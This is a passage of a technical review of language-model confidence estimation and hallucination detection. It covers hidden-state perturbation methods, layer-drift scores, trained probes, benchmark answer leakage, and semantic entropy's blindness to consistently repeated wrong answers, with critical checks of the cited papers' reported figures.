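| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 16.6% | 21.5% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
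| | Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 49.7% | 20.4% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 4.5% | 32.2% | 17.8% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 4.6% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.7% | 34.4% | 9.4% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 6.8% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 28.4% | 22.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

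CCPS had the lowest ECE in all twelve cases. Its AUROC was clearly higher on most multiple-choice tests, but on open-ended answers CT had a slightly higher AUROC with two of the four models.

Some of the baseline results are doubtful. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, LitCab has a reported ECE of 43.2 per cent and a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) of 0.159. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.187 here, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. SAPLMA, a probe trained directly on hidden states, had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on every test, which is no better than guessing and suggests a problem with its training.

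The comparison also lacks the simplest baseline, the undisturbed probability or entropy of the answer. Original entropy was consistently an important feature in the trained classifiers, and high entropy lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer. A larger logit gap after the disturbance and a longer distance to a flip both raised that chance. Retraining the classifier on only the twelve undisturbed features would show how much the disturbance contributes, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues report no such test.

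### Labels and transfer to new tasks

The TCB can be computed for any open model without labelled answers, but its formula doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. In the Felix problem, treating a low TCB as a warning would have flagged the one correct answer first. CCPS uses labels to learn how much weight to give each sign of stability, so it could learn to assign lower confidence to answers with a pattern that usually accompanies errors. It cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if both have the same features.

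CCPS generalised fairly well to the new questions. About 81 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's training answers were correct, compared with 51 per cent of its MMLU-Pro answers, yet the ECE on MMLU-Pro was only 4.2 per cent. A classifier that had learned only the success rate in the training data would have been far too confident. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC was 0.81 on MMLU and 0.74 on MMLU-Pro.

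Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested only a narrow kind of transfer. Their training and test questions had the same format, with five worked examples in each prompt, and they trained separate classifiers for multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They did not apply a classifier trained on one format or model to another, and they did not test long explanations, code or chains of reasoning. They also warn that the length and number of perturbation steps may need retuning for other models and tasks.

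### Disturbances that no prompt produces

Rewording a prompt changes the hidden states at every layer and position, but the last hidden state is always one that some prompt can produce. The TCB and CCPS change the last hidden state without that restriction, so the result may be a state that the model never reaches in use.

Any shift that puts B ahead of A must move the last hidden state by at least $r$, the length of the smallest flip, in the direction opposite to $w_A - w_B$. Paraphrases that move it by less than $r$ therefore cannot change the top token, and whether a larger shift changes it depends on the shift's direction. Liu and Chu's shifts of about 70 in Llama3.2-3B are longer than the largest CCPS disturbance, though lengths from different models are not strictly comparable.

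*A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) compared random hidden-state shifts with the worst possible one in a small model that follows commands in a grid world. A shift of length 0.5 moved the output by 0.84 in the worst direction and by an average of 0.095 in random directions. The effect of a paraphrase probably lies between the two.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a radius within which small changes to a token's input embedding should not hurt performance much, but notes that replacing one token with another can change the embedding by more than that.

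CCPS can work with unrealistic disturbances, as long as the model's response to them correlates with correctness. The TCB can predict the effect of rewording only if its disturbances are realistic. A direct test would compute the TCB, or the smallest disturbance that flips the answer, for each question, then reword the questions and check whether the least stable answers changed most often. Liu and colleagues report results for whole sets of prompts, not for individual answers. The closest evidence is discouraging. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, the margin on the original input hardly predicted which answers would change.

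Disturbing the prompt instead of the hidden states avoids the problem of unrealistic states but takes more computation. *CaliDist*, a 2026 method, adds irrelevant or misleading text to the prompt, measures how the model's prediction and uncertainty change, and adjusts the original confidence accordingly. Each added distraction requires another run of the whole model, whereas CCPS repeats only the output layer.

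## Whether drift in hidden states detects wrong answers

The TCB and CCPS measure how a model's output responds to a disturbed hidden state. Other methods record how hidden states change, without disturbing them, as the prompt grows longer or as a token passes through the layers. They treat this movement as a sign of hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that such methods can detect hallucinations. The main evidence against them is a large comparison that attributes many high scores to faulty benchmarks, but the comparison is also flawed.

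### Drift as context accumulates

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between hallucination and drift by gradually adding text to prompts. Six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In each of 15 rounds, the prompt gained another snippet, written by GPT-4o and checked by people. In one series, the snippets were relevant to the question and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. In the other, they were irrelevant, and the paper describes them as misleading in one place and as factual but unrelated in another.

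Automatic checks labelled an answer a hallucination if its meaning was too far from the best reference answer, if it contained a name, number or technical term that no reference contained, or if no reference implied it.

Wei and colleagues used four measures to compare a model's internal state in each round with its state for the question alone. Cosine drift is the cosine distance between the last-layer hidden states at the final token. The other three measures use attention weights, which determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. They are the rise in the entropy of the weights, the JS divergence between the old and new weights, and the Spearman correlation between their rankings. The table gives results for one of the models, Falcon3-7B.

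| Snippets | Round | Hallucination rate | Cosine drift | Entropy drift | JS drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1 | 0.82 | 0.343 | 1.12 | 0.674 |
| | 7 | 0.88 | 0.306 | 2.00 | 0.690 |
| | 15 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 2.32 | 0.691 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0.92 | 0.361 | 1.19 | 0.677 |
| | 7 | 1.00 | 0.308 | 1.75 | 0.690 |
| | 15 | 1.00 | 0.343 | 1.97 | 0.692 |

With irrelevant snippets, the hallucination rate was already between 0.88 and 0.96 in the first round and reached 1.00 in every model by the fifth. Wei and colleagues conclude that hallucination and drift grow together and level off after about five to seven rounds. They describe this as causal evidence that drift raises the risk of hallucination.

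The growth is less regular than they suggest. With relevant snippets, the rate for Llama3-8B was 0.90 in the first round, fell to 0.86 in the third and returned to 0.90 in the last. All the published rates are multiples of 0.02, so the experiment probably used about 50 questions, in which case a single answer would change a rate by 0.02. The results for Llama3-8B in rounds 7 and 15 are identical to those for Qwen2.5-1.5B in every column, probably because of a copying error.

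### Context length as an explanation

Every round makes the prompt longer, and three of the four drift measures depend on length. To compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a long one, Wei and colleagues pad the shorter list of weights with values close to zero. The JS divergence between the two lists can then grow with prompt length even when the model's way of distributing attention stays the same. For a model that always spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the divergence is 0.53 nats if the prompt becomes ten times as long and 0.67 nats if it becomes a hundred times as long.

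The JS drift of about 0.69 that Wei and colleagues report is the ceiling of JS divergence, 0.693 nats, and the drift was already close to it after one snippet. Wei and colleagues instead interpret this value as a threshold at which attention "locks" and hallucinations become resistant to correction.

In round 3 with relevant snippets, the Spearman correlation was −0.0368 for both Qwen models, −0.0371 for both Falcon models and −0.0390 for both Llama models. Models from the same family split text into the same tokens, so their prompts have the same length. The correlation probably reflects this length. If it reflected what the models attended to, a model with 7 billion parameters would be very unlikely to match one with 1 billion to four decimals.

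Entropy drift also tends to rise with prompt length, because the maximum entropy of $n$ weights is $\log n$. Making a prompt ten times as long raises this maximum by 2.3 nats, and Falcon3-7B's entropy drift rose by only 1.2 between the first and last rounds.

Cosine drift doesn't depend on length in this way, and it doesn't follow the hallucination rate either. With relevant snippets, it fell in Falcon3-7B from 0.343 to 0.307. In Llama3-8B, it rose from 0.193 to 0.239 by the third round and then fell to 0.212. With irrelevant snippets, it fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.139 to 0.063 by the ninth round, although every answer counted as a hallucination by then.

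Length may have raised the hallucination rate too. Wei and colleagues also scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. For Falcon3-7B with relevant snippets, ROUGE-L was 0.120, 0.062, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.026 in rounds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The reciprocals of these scores rise almost evenly, at about 8, 16, 24, 31 and 39, which would fit scored text that grew by the same amount in every round. They also used BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors of a separate encoder. From round 9 on, the average BERTScore was 0.8228 for both Qwen models, both Falcon models and Llama3-8B.

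Different models' answers would not normally have the same average score to four decimals. The simplest explanation is that the program scored the accumulated snippets followed by the answer, and that BERTScore's encoder, which usually truncates its input at about 500 tokens, dropped the answer. If so, any name that appeared in a snippet but not in the references would have counted as a hallucination, whatever the model answered.

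A better test would compare right and wrong answers within the same round, where the prompts have similar lengths. Wei and colleagues report no such comparison and no AUROC, so their experiment gives no good evidence that drift over accumulating context can detect a wrong answer.

### Drift across layers as a label-free score

Studies of drift across layers do compare right and wrong answers. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, proposed a score that needs neither training nor labelled answers. It combines two quantities, both calculated from the hidden states of the answer's tokens. Dispersion is the average distance of the tokens from their mean within a layer, averaged over all layers. Drift is the average distance between neighbouring layers,

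$$\frac{\|m_2 - m_1\| + \|m_3 - m_2\| + \cdots + \|m_L - m_{L-1}\|}{L-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $m_l$ is the mean hidden state at layer $l$ of the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token. D2HScore rescales dispersion and drift and averages them.

Ding and colleagues expect wrong answers to have lower scores. They argue that a model that reasons well refines its representation step by step, and that little movement therefore suggests failed reasoning. For Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.76 and dispersion alone had 0.74.

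Across sixteen combinations of model and English benchmark, D2HScore had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the entropy of the next-token distributions. It scored highest of the eight methods in fourteen combinations. Its highest value, 0.98, came from a DeepSeek reasoning model on Belebele, a reading test, but entropy reached 0.93 there. Some of this performance may come from detecting unfinished answers, because Ding and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and reasoning models often write more than that.

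*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of the path through the layers instead of its length. For each token, the method calculates the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the last layer's, then finds the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. The stability score is one minus the variance of the similarities before the bend, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. A confident model should have a stable curve at first and then approach the final state quickly. The method averages the two scores for each token and combines these averages across tokens using attention weights.

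Across six Qwen and Llama models and four sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. The highest was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, where the strongest baseline reached 0.77. The method needs only one answer per question. On one dataset, it took about one hour with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while methods based on repeated sampling took 25 hours.

The results for the separate scores are hard to reconcile with these figures. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.51 and the convergence score 0.47, but their average had 0.77. If the two scores were jointly normal, with the same variances and correlation for right and wrong answers, no positively weighted average of them could exceed 0.51. Real scores need not be normal, but such a large gain from averaging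 two nearly uninformative scores needs an explanation. Bu and colleagues say only that the scores are complementary.

### Learning the pattern from labelled answers

A label-free score has to assume in advance which kind of movement indicates an error. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. The paper examines Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), an earlier label-free method based on how far, and at what angle, the average hidden state moves between neighbouring layers. On a set of science questions, one version of CoE had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the score would raise the second value to 0.68, but some labelled answers are needed to know that it should be reversed.

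Srey and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the distance and angle, using answers labeled right or wrong. Its AUROC was consistently higher than the fixed rule's. Movement between layers therefore contains some information about correctness, but how the two are related differs from model to model.

Their own method, SIVR, makes a weaker assumption, that uncertainty affects how spread out a token's hidden states are across the layers. It measures this spread in two ways. One, the log determinant of the covariance matrix, depends on the volume the states occupy. The other, circular variance, depends only on their directions:

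$$c_t = 1 - \left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^{l}}{\|h_t^{l}\|}\right\|$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input. The circular variance is 0 if all the states point the same way and 1 if their directions cancel out. SIVR adds the entropy of the next-token distribution and a compressed version of the hidden states. A small neural network takes these values as input, token by token, and learns to predict whether the answer is wrong. In one example, which falsely stated that Praia is a city in Portugal, the spread rose sharply at the word "Portugal". Averaging over the whole answer would have hidden this rise.

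The table gives the mean AUROC over twelve datasets and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. SAPLMA is a probe on the last token's hidden state, and TAD is a probe that uses attention weights and token probabilities.

| Method | Needs labelled answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SIVR | yes | 0.795 |
| TAD | yes | 0.764 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.749 |
| Entropy | no | 0.669 |
| CoE, angle-based combination | no | 0.569 |
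| CoE, simple difference | no | 0.491 |

Five of the twelve datasets ask the model to judge whether a given statement is true. On the other seven, which are question-answering sets, SIVR averaged 0.75, with scores ranging from 0.51 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU to 0.89 for two of the models on TriviaQA. With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, SIVR scored 0.64 and CCPS scored 0.77, but CCPS was trained on far more answers and the two studies prompted the model differently.

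Srey and colleagues retrained the classifier for Ministral-8B on selected features to measure each part's contribution. The two measures of spread alone gave an average of 0.71, and adding entropy raised it to 0.76. The hidden states without any measure of movement gave 0.75, and the full method reached 0.78. The spread across layers is therefore a useful summary, but the hidden states already provide most of what it contributes.

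SAPLMA's average of 0.75 also supports the suspicion that something went wrong with its training in the CCPS study.

### Benchmarks that give away the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six benchmarks and argues that benchmark design explains much of the field's reported progress. It reports that in four of the benchmarks (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. The model then reads one of these as the response, and the detector has to decide from the hidden states whether it is false. A detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording between correct and false answers, even if the hidden states contain no information about the model's uncertainty.

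To measure this effect, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built TXTEMB, a baseline that compares the words of the false and reference answers, giving more weight to rare words. It uses nothing from inside the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a method's AUROC is within 0.05 of TXTEMB's, Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the result to the benchmark.

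TXTEMB is not a fair comparison because it needs the reference answer, which no working detector has. Its formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how it ranks the two answers within a pair. A classifier that uses only the wording of the response would be a better control.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with their own method, DRIFT. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. The drop is consistent with the embedding comparisons, in which HaluEval's false answers were easy to tell from correct ones.

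DRIFT takes the hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the model's depth and averages each over the tokens of the response. For each of the six pairs of layers $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$\phi_{ab} = \big[\,h^{b} - h^{a},\ \cos(h^{a}, h^{b}),\ \|h^{b} - h^{a}\|\,\big]$$

For Llama-3.3-70B this gives 49,164 numbers per response, and a logistic regression learns from labelled examples which of them indicate a hallucination. DRIFT was developed from *HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025), which looks for shifts in both hidden states and token probabilities as a model generates text.

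### Results without ready-made answers

In the other two benchmarks, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt contains no answer. RAGTruth contains responses based on retrieved documents, and experts marked whether each response was faithful to them. HaluBench covers questions from several fields, and its labels come from an automated judge. The table gives the AUROC of selected methods with Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT-concat is a version of DRIFT that uses the hidden states directly instead of the differences between layers.

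| Method | What it uses | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | differences between layers, with labels | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT-concat | hidden states at several layers, with labels | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | last token's hidden state, with labels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | several sampled answers, with labels | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
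| Activation variance | hidden states of ten sampled answers, with labels | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HalluShift, simplified | cosine distance between two layers | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| INSIDE | spread of hidden states over sampled answers | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | contradictions between sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TXTEMB | wording only, with the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | n/a | 0.77 |

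Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only methods that reliably detect hallucinations on HaluBench. They say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and that none was significantly better than chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own table contradicts both statements. On HaluBench, HaMI, activation variance and a few other methods also scored 0.80 or more. On RAGTruth, activation variance reached 0.78, while PRISM fell to 0.39. The 0.78 is the only sign in the comparison that internal states can detect answers that are unfaithful to retrieved documents, but the paper does not discuss it. Activation variance compares ten answers to the same prompt, so if the figure is right, the useful signal was variation between repeated runs rather than drift between layers.

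The successful probes also don't show that drift explains their success. Across twelve models, DRIFT had a mean AUROC of 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.669 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.883 and 0.718 for DRIFT-concat. A linear classifier that receives the hidden states can compute the differences between them, so calculating those differences beforehand adds almost nothing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the success to the choice of upper layers. In single-layer tests on HaluBench, the AUROC rose from 0.74 at 20 per cent of the depth to 0.90 at 85 per cent.

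The simplified HalluShift has the same problem as CoE. It scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which is well below chance, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu call its results near chance. Reversing the score would give 0.69. The hidden states of hallucinated answers there tended to move less between the two layers, as Ding and colleagues expected. The score was close to 0.5 on the other three benchmarks in the table. The result is also weak evidence about the original HalluShift, because the simplified version leaves out the token probabilities and reduces the hidden states to one cosine distance.

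### How far to trust the comparison

*PARALLAX* is a preprint by the developers of DRIFT, one of the leading methods. They fixed DRIFT's settings before looking at the RAGTruth and HaluBench test data, and they report that SAPLMA does equally well, so favouritism is less of a concern than the inconsistencies in the results. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a list of verified scores and 0.64 in a test of transfer between benchmarks. On MedHallu, the corresponding values are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40.

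Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared all 22 methods on only one model. On the other eleven models, they tested only DRIFT, DRIFT-concat, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT, using two benchmarks. Most of the drift measures compare layers, and none compares the hidden states for two wordings of a prompt, so the study does not show whether drift between wordings can detect errors.

The comparison may have been unfair to some of the label-free methods. INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT rely on differences between several answers to the same prompt, but according to the technical appendix, all text was generated at a temperature of 0 to eliminate random variation. If so, the ten samples for each prompt were nearly identical, and these methods could do no better than chance. INSIDE's score of exactly 0.50 on four of the six benchmarks would fit this explanation.

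The models may also have been processing other systems' answers. RAGTruth's expert labels apply to responses collected before Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024. If the experiment used those responses, Llama-3.3-70B processed text it had not generated, and its hidden states reflect its response to another model's mistakes. This could explain why token probabilities did little better than chance in the comparison, with an AUROC of 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.56 on HaluBench, while the entropy of a model's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.67 in Srey and colleagues' tests. It would also make the poor results on RAGTruth less relevant to detecting errors in a model's own answers.

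HaluBench may be too easy for a different reason. TXTEMB scored 0.77 on it, so the benchmark's right and wrong answers differ in wording. However, a diagram in the paper gives TXTEMB's score on such benchmarks as about 0.50. DRIFT also had an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench after training only on HaluEval, which suggests that the two benchmarks share some surface features.

The automated judge adds to the uncertainty, because a probe trained and tested on its verdicts learns to predict them, including the mistaken ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors based on language models look better than they are when the test labels also come from a language model. That finding doesn't apply directly to probes on hidden states, but it is a reason to treat 0.91 as an upper estimate. The study also supports the poor results for retrieved documents, where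 all its detectors performed poorly, including supervised ones, and did worse when the context was longer than 5,000 characters.

### Whether the positive studies used the affected benchmarks

Answer leakage cannot explain the positive results for drift across layers. Ding and colleagues used GSM8K, TheoremQA, MMLU, Belebele and a multilingual version of GSM8K. Bu and colleagues used four sets of reading or factual questions, GSM8K and a translation task. Neither study used any of the six benchmarks in the comparison, and none of the six is among Srey and colleagues' twelve datasets. Wei and colleagues did use one of the six, TruthfulQA, but their models wrote their own answers. Leakage depends on what the researcher puts in the prompt, so a benchmark that leaks answers in one study may not do so in another.

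The correctness labels are a more likely source of inflated scores. Bu and colleagues judged correctness with exact matching, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-L systematically overestimate how well detectors work on question answering, and that counting the words in an answer can detect errors as well as complex methods. These findings are related because ROUGE-L, like the word-level F1 score for NarrativeQA, tends to mark long correct answers as wrong. Any internal measure that varies with answer length will therefore seem to detect errors.

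Srey and colleagues used ROUGE-L for TriviaQA and SciQ, where SIVR's AUROC averaged 0.87. It averaged 0.64 on the three multiple-choice sets, where wording matters less, but 0.82 on the two mathematics sets, so ROUGE-L probably doesn't fully explain the difference. TriviaQA may be easier for detectors. Ding and colleagues used exact matching throughout. Neither they nor Bu and colleagues report a baseline based on answer length.

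Labelled examples can show whether high drift indicates a right or wrong answer, but only for questions like the ones in the training set. When Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC of a classifier using hidden states fell by 22 points to 0.49. With measures of spread across layers combined with entropy, it fell by 12 points to 0.61. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found much the same for DRIFT, whose AUROC on benchmarks it had not been trained on was between 0.31 and 0.60, except in the transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench. A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 on questions like its training data may therefore be no better than guessing on the questions a user asks.

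## Answers that are stable and wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a measure of variability then scores that answer like a reliable correct one. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, has this weakness because it relies on the assumption that a model without the relevant knowledge will answer differently each time. Many errors do fit this assumption. Semantic entropy also needs no labels, whereas detectors trained on labelled answers often fail on new kinds of questions.

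### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. To compute it, one samples several answers to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. A smaller language model, trained to recognise implication, checks for this. Its input combines each answer with the question, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. On 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, its results matched their labels 92.7 per cent of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent for CoQA.

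The probability $P(c \mid x)$ of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all answers in its group, and semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

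The 2023 formula for estimating the entropy from samples averages $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. Taken literally, it would give 1.20 for this example. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its probability, which gives 0.33. It also introduces a version for models that don't release token probabilities, which uses each group's share of the samples. With the paper's ten samples per question, an answer with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear 35 per cent of the time. When that happens and the sampled answers all have the same meaning, the estimate is zero.

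### Arbitrary errors and consistent ones

Farquhar and colleagues propose semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with something irrelevant, such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

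Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Consistent wrong answers also counted as errors, so the figure for confabulations alone should be higher. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured detection separately for self-consistent and inconsistent errors. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. All other errors are inconsistent. The table gives the mean AUROC over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

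| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. If all sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so a correct answer can only tie with the wrong one or look more suspect. Halperin's Semantic Box likewise puts confident confabulations and easy correct answers in the same class. The low score for answer probability is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. These models assigned their self-consistent errors nearly as much probability as their correct answers.

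The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples produce the more probable token 21 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and all 15 samples produce the more probable token 83 per cent of the time.

In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Errors that semantic entropy can't detect therefore made up a higher share of the larger models' errors.

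A second model helps detect these errors because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Part of the gain comes from the second model's broader knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's hidden states. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845.

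### Weaker results in recent tests

In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy. They tested one model, Mistral-7B, on a benchmark they assembled from seven question sets. Their own method, also called BEACON, is a classifier trained on 31 features, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers under paraphrase. It scored 0.81. A stand-in for SelfCheckGPT, which like semantic entropy compares sampled answers, scored 0.58, not far from SelfCheckGPT's results in *PARALLAX*.

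Errors in the correctness labels may have lowered the result for semantic entropy. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of a reference answer. They acknowledge that similarity doesn't perfectly capture correctness. A wrong number in an answer, for example, may barely lower the similarity. Labelling errors unrelated to a detector's score push its AUROC towards 0.5.

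The benchmark also mixes question sets with very different error rates, from 27 per cent on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) to 85 per cent on MuSiQue (multi-step reasoning). A classifier can therefore do well partly by recognising which set a question came from. BEACON scored only 0.54 to 0.75 when trained and tested within a single set, although less training data may account for some of the drop. Another single feature, cluster entropy, scored 0.28 on the mixture. Bera and colleagues treat it as a weak signal, but reversing it would give 0.72, well above semantic entropy.

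BEACON scored 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions with no answer in the accompanying text. One explanation given for this score is that Mistral-7B consistently invented answers to these questions instead of refusing, so its responses showed no uncertainty.

Newer models also make many errors that are consistent across samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve comparisons, but never above 0.6. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a high answer probability predicted correctness when an 8-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning, but predicted error when it reasoned first.

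### Calling stable errors something else

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use "hallucination" only for instability, in which prompts with the same meaning lead to different answers. They therefore classify a stable wrong answer as bias or missing knowledge.

To measure instability, they generate $k$ paraphrases of a prompt $x$ and have the model answer each one with greedy decoding. Paraphrase Consistency is the share of paraphrases that lead to the most common answer:

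$$\mathrm{PC@}k(x) = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$. Semantic Stability is the average over a set of prompts. PC@k is not the chance that two paraphrases give the same answer. If three of ten answers agree and the other seven all differ, PC@10 is 0.3, but only 3 of the 45 pairs match.

PC@k and semantic entropy can disagree because greedy decoding doesn't show how close the alternatives are in probability. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4 under every paraphrase, PC@k is 1, but semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum for two answers.

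Flouro and Chadwick tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, before and after compression. Their method removes parameters in stages and retrains the model to match the output probabilities of a larger one. Semantic Stability was 23.8 per cent for the original model and peaked at 55.9 per cent with 32 per cent of the parameters removed. It was 51.4 per cent with 62 per cent removed.

A second test used ten paraphrases of each prompt. Compression raised stability only from 0.296 to 0.316 on 50 arithmetic prompts and lowered it from 0.440 to 0.232 on 50 factual prompts. The average over both sets fell from 0.37 to 0.27, so the gain in the first test must depend heavily on the prompts. The small gain in arithmetic may be a scoring artifact, since Flouro and Chadwick write that the original model's answers varied in format.

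The paper attributes the fall in stability on factual prompts to the compressed model settling on stable wrong answers, but such answers would have raised stability, as they did in the paper's own example. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, for a PC@10 of 0.20. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases, for a PC@10 of 0.60.

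The definition lets researchers measure hallucination without knowing the correct answers. It also separates learned misconceptions from random guesses, and the two may need different remedies. It doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe an answer. Under this definition, the original model hallucinated more than the compressed one, even though it sometimes said Jupiter. Farquhar and colleagues' term "confabulation" avoids this problem because it applies only to wrong claims.

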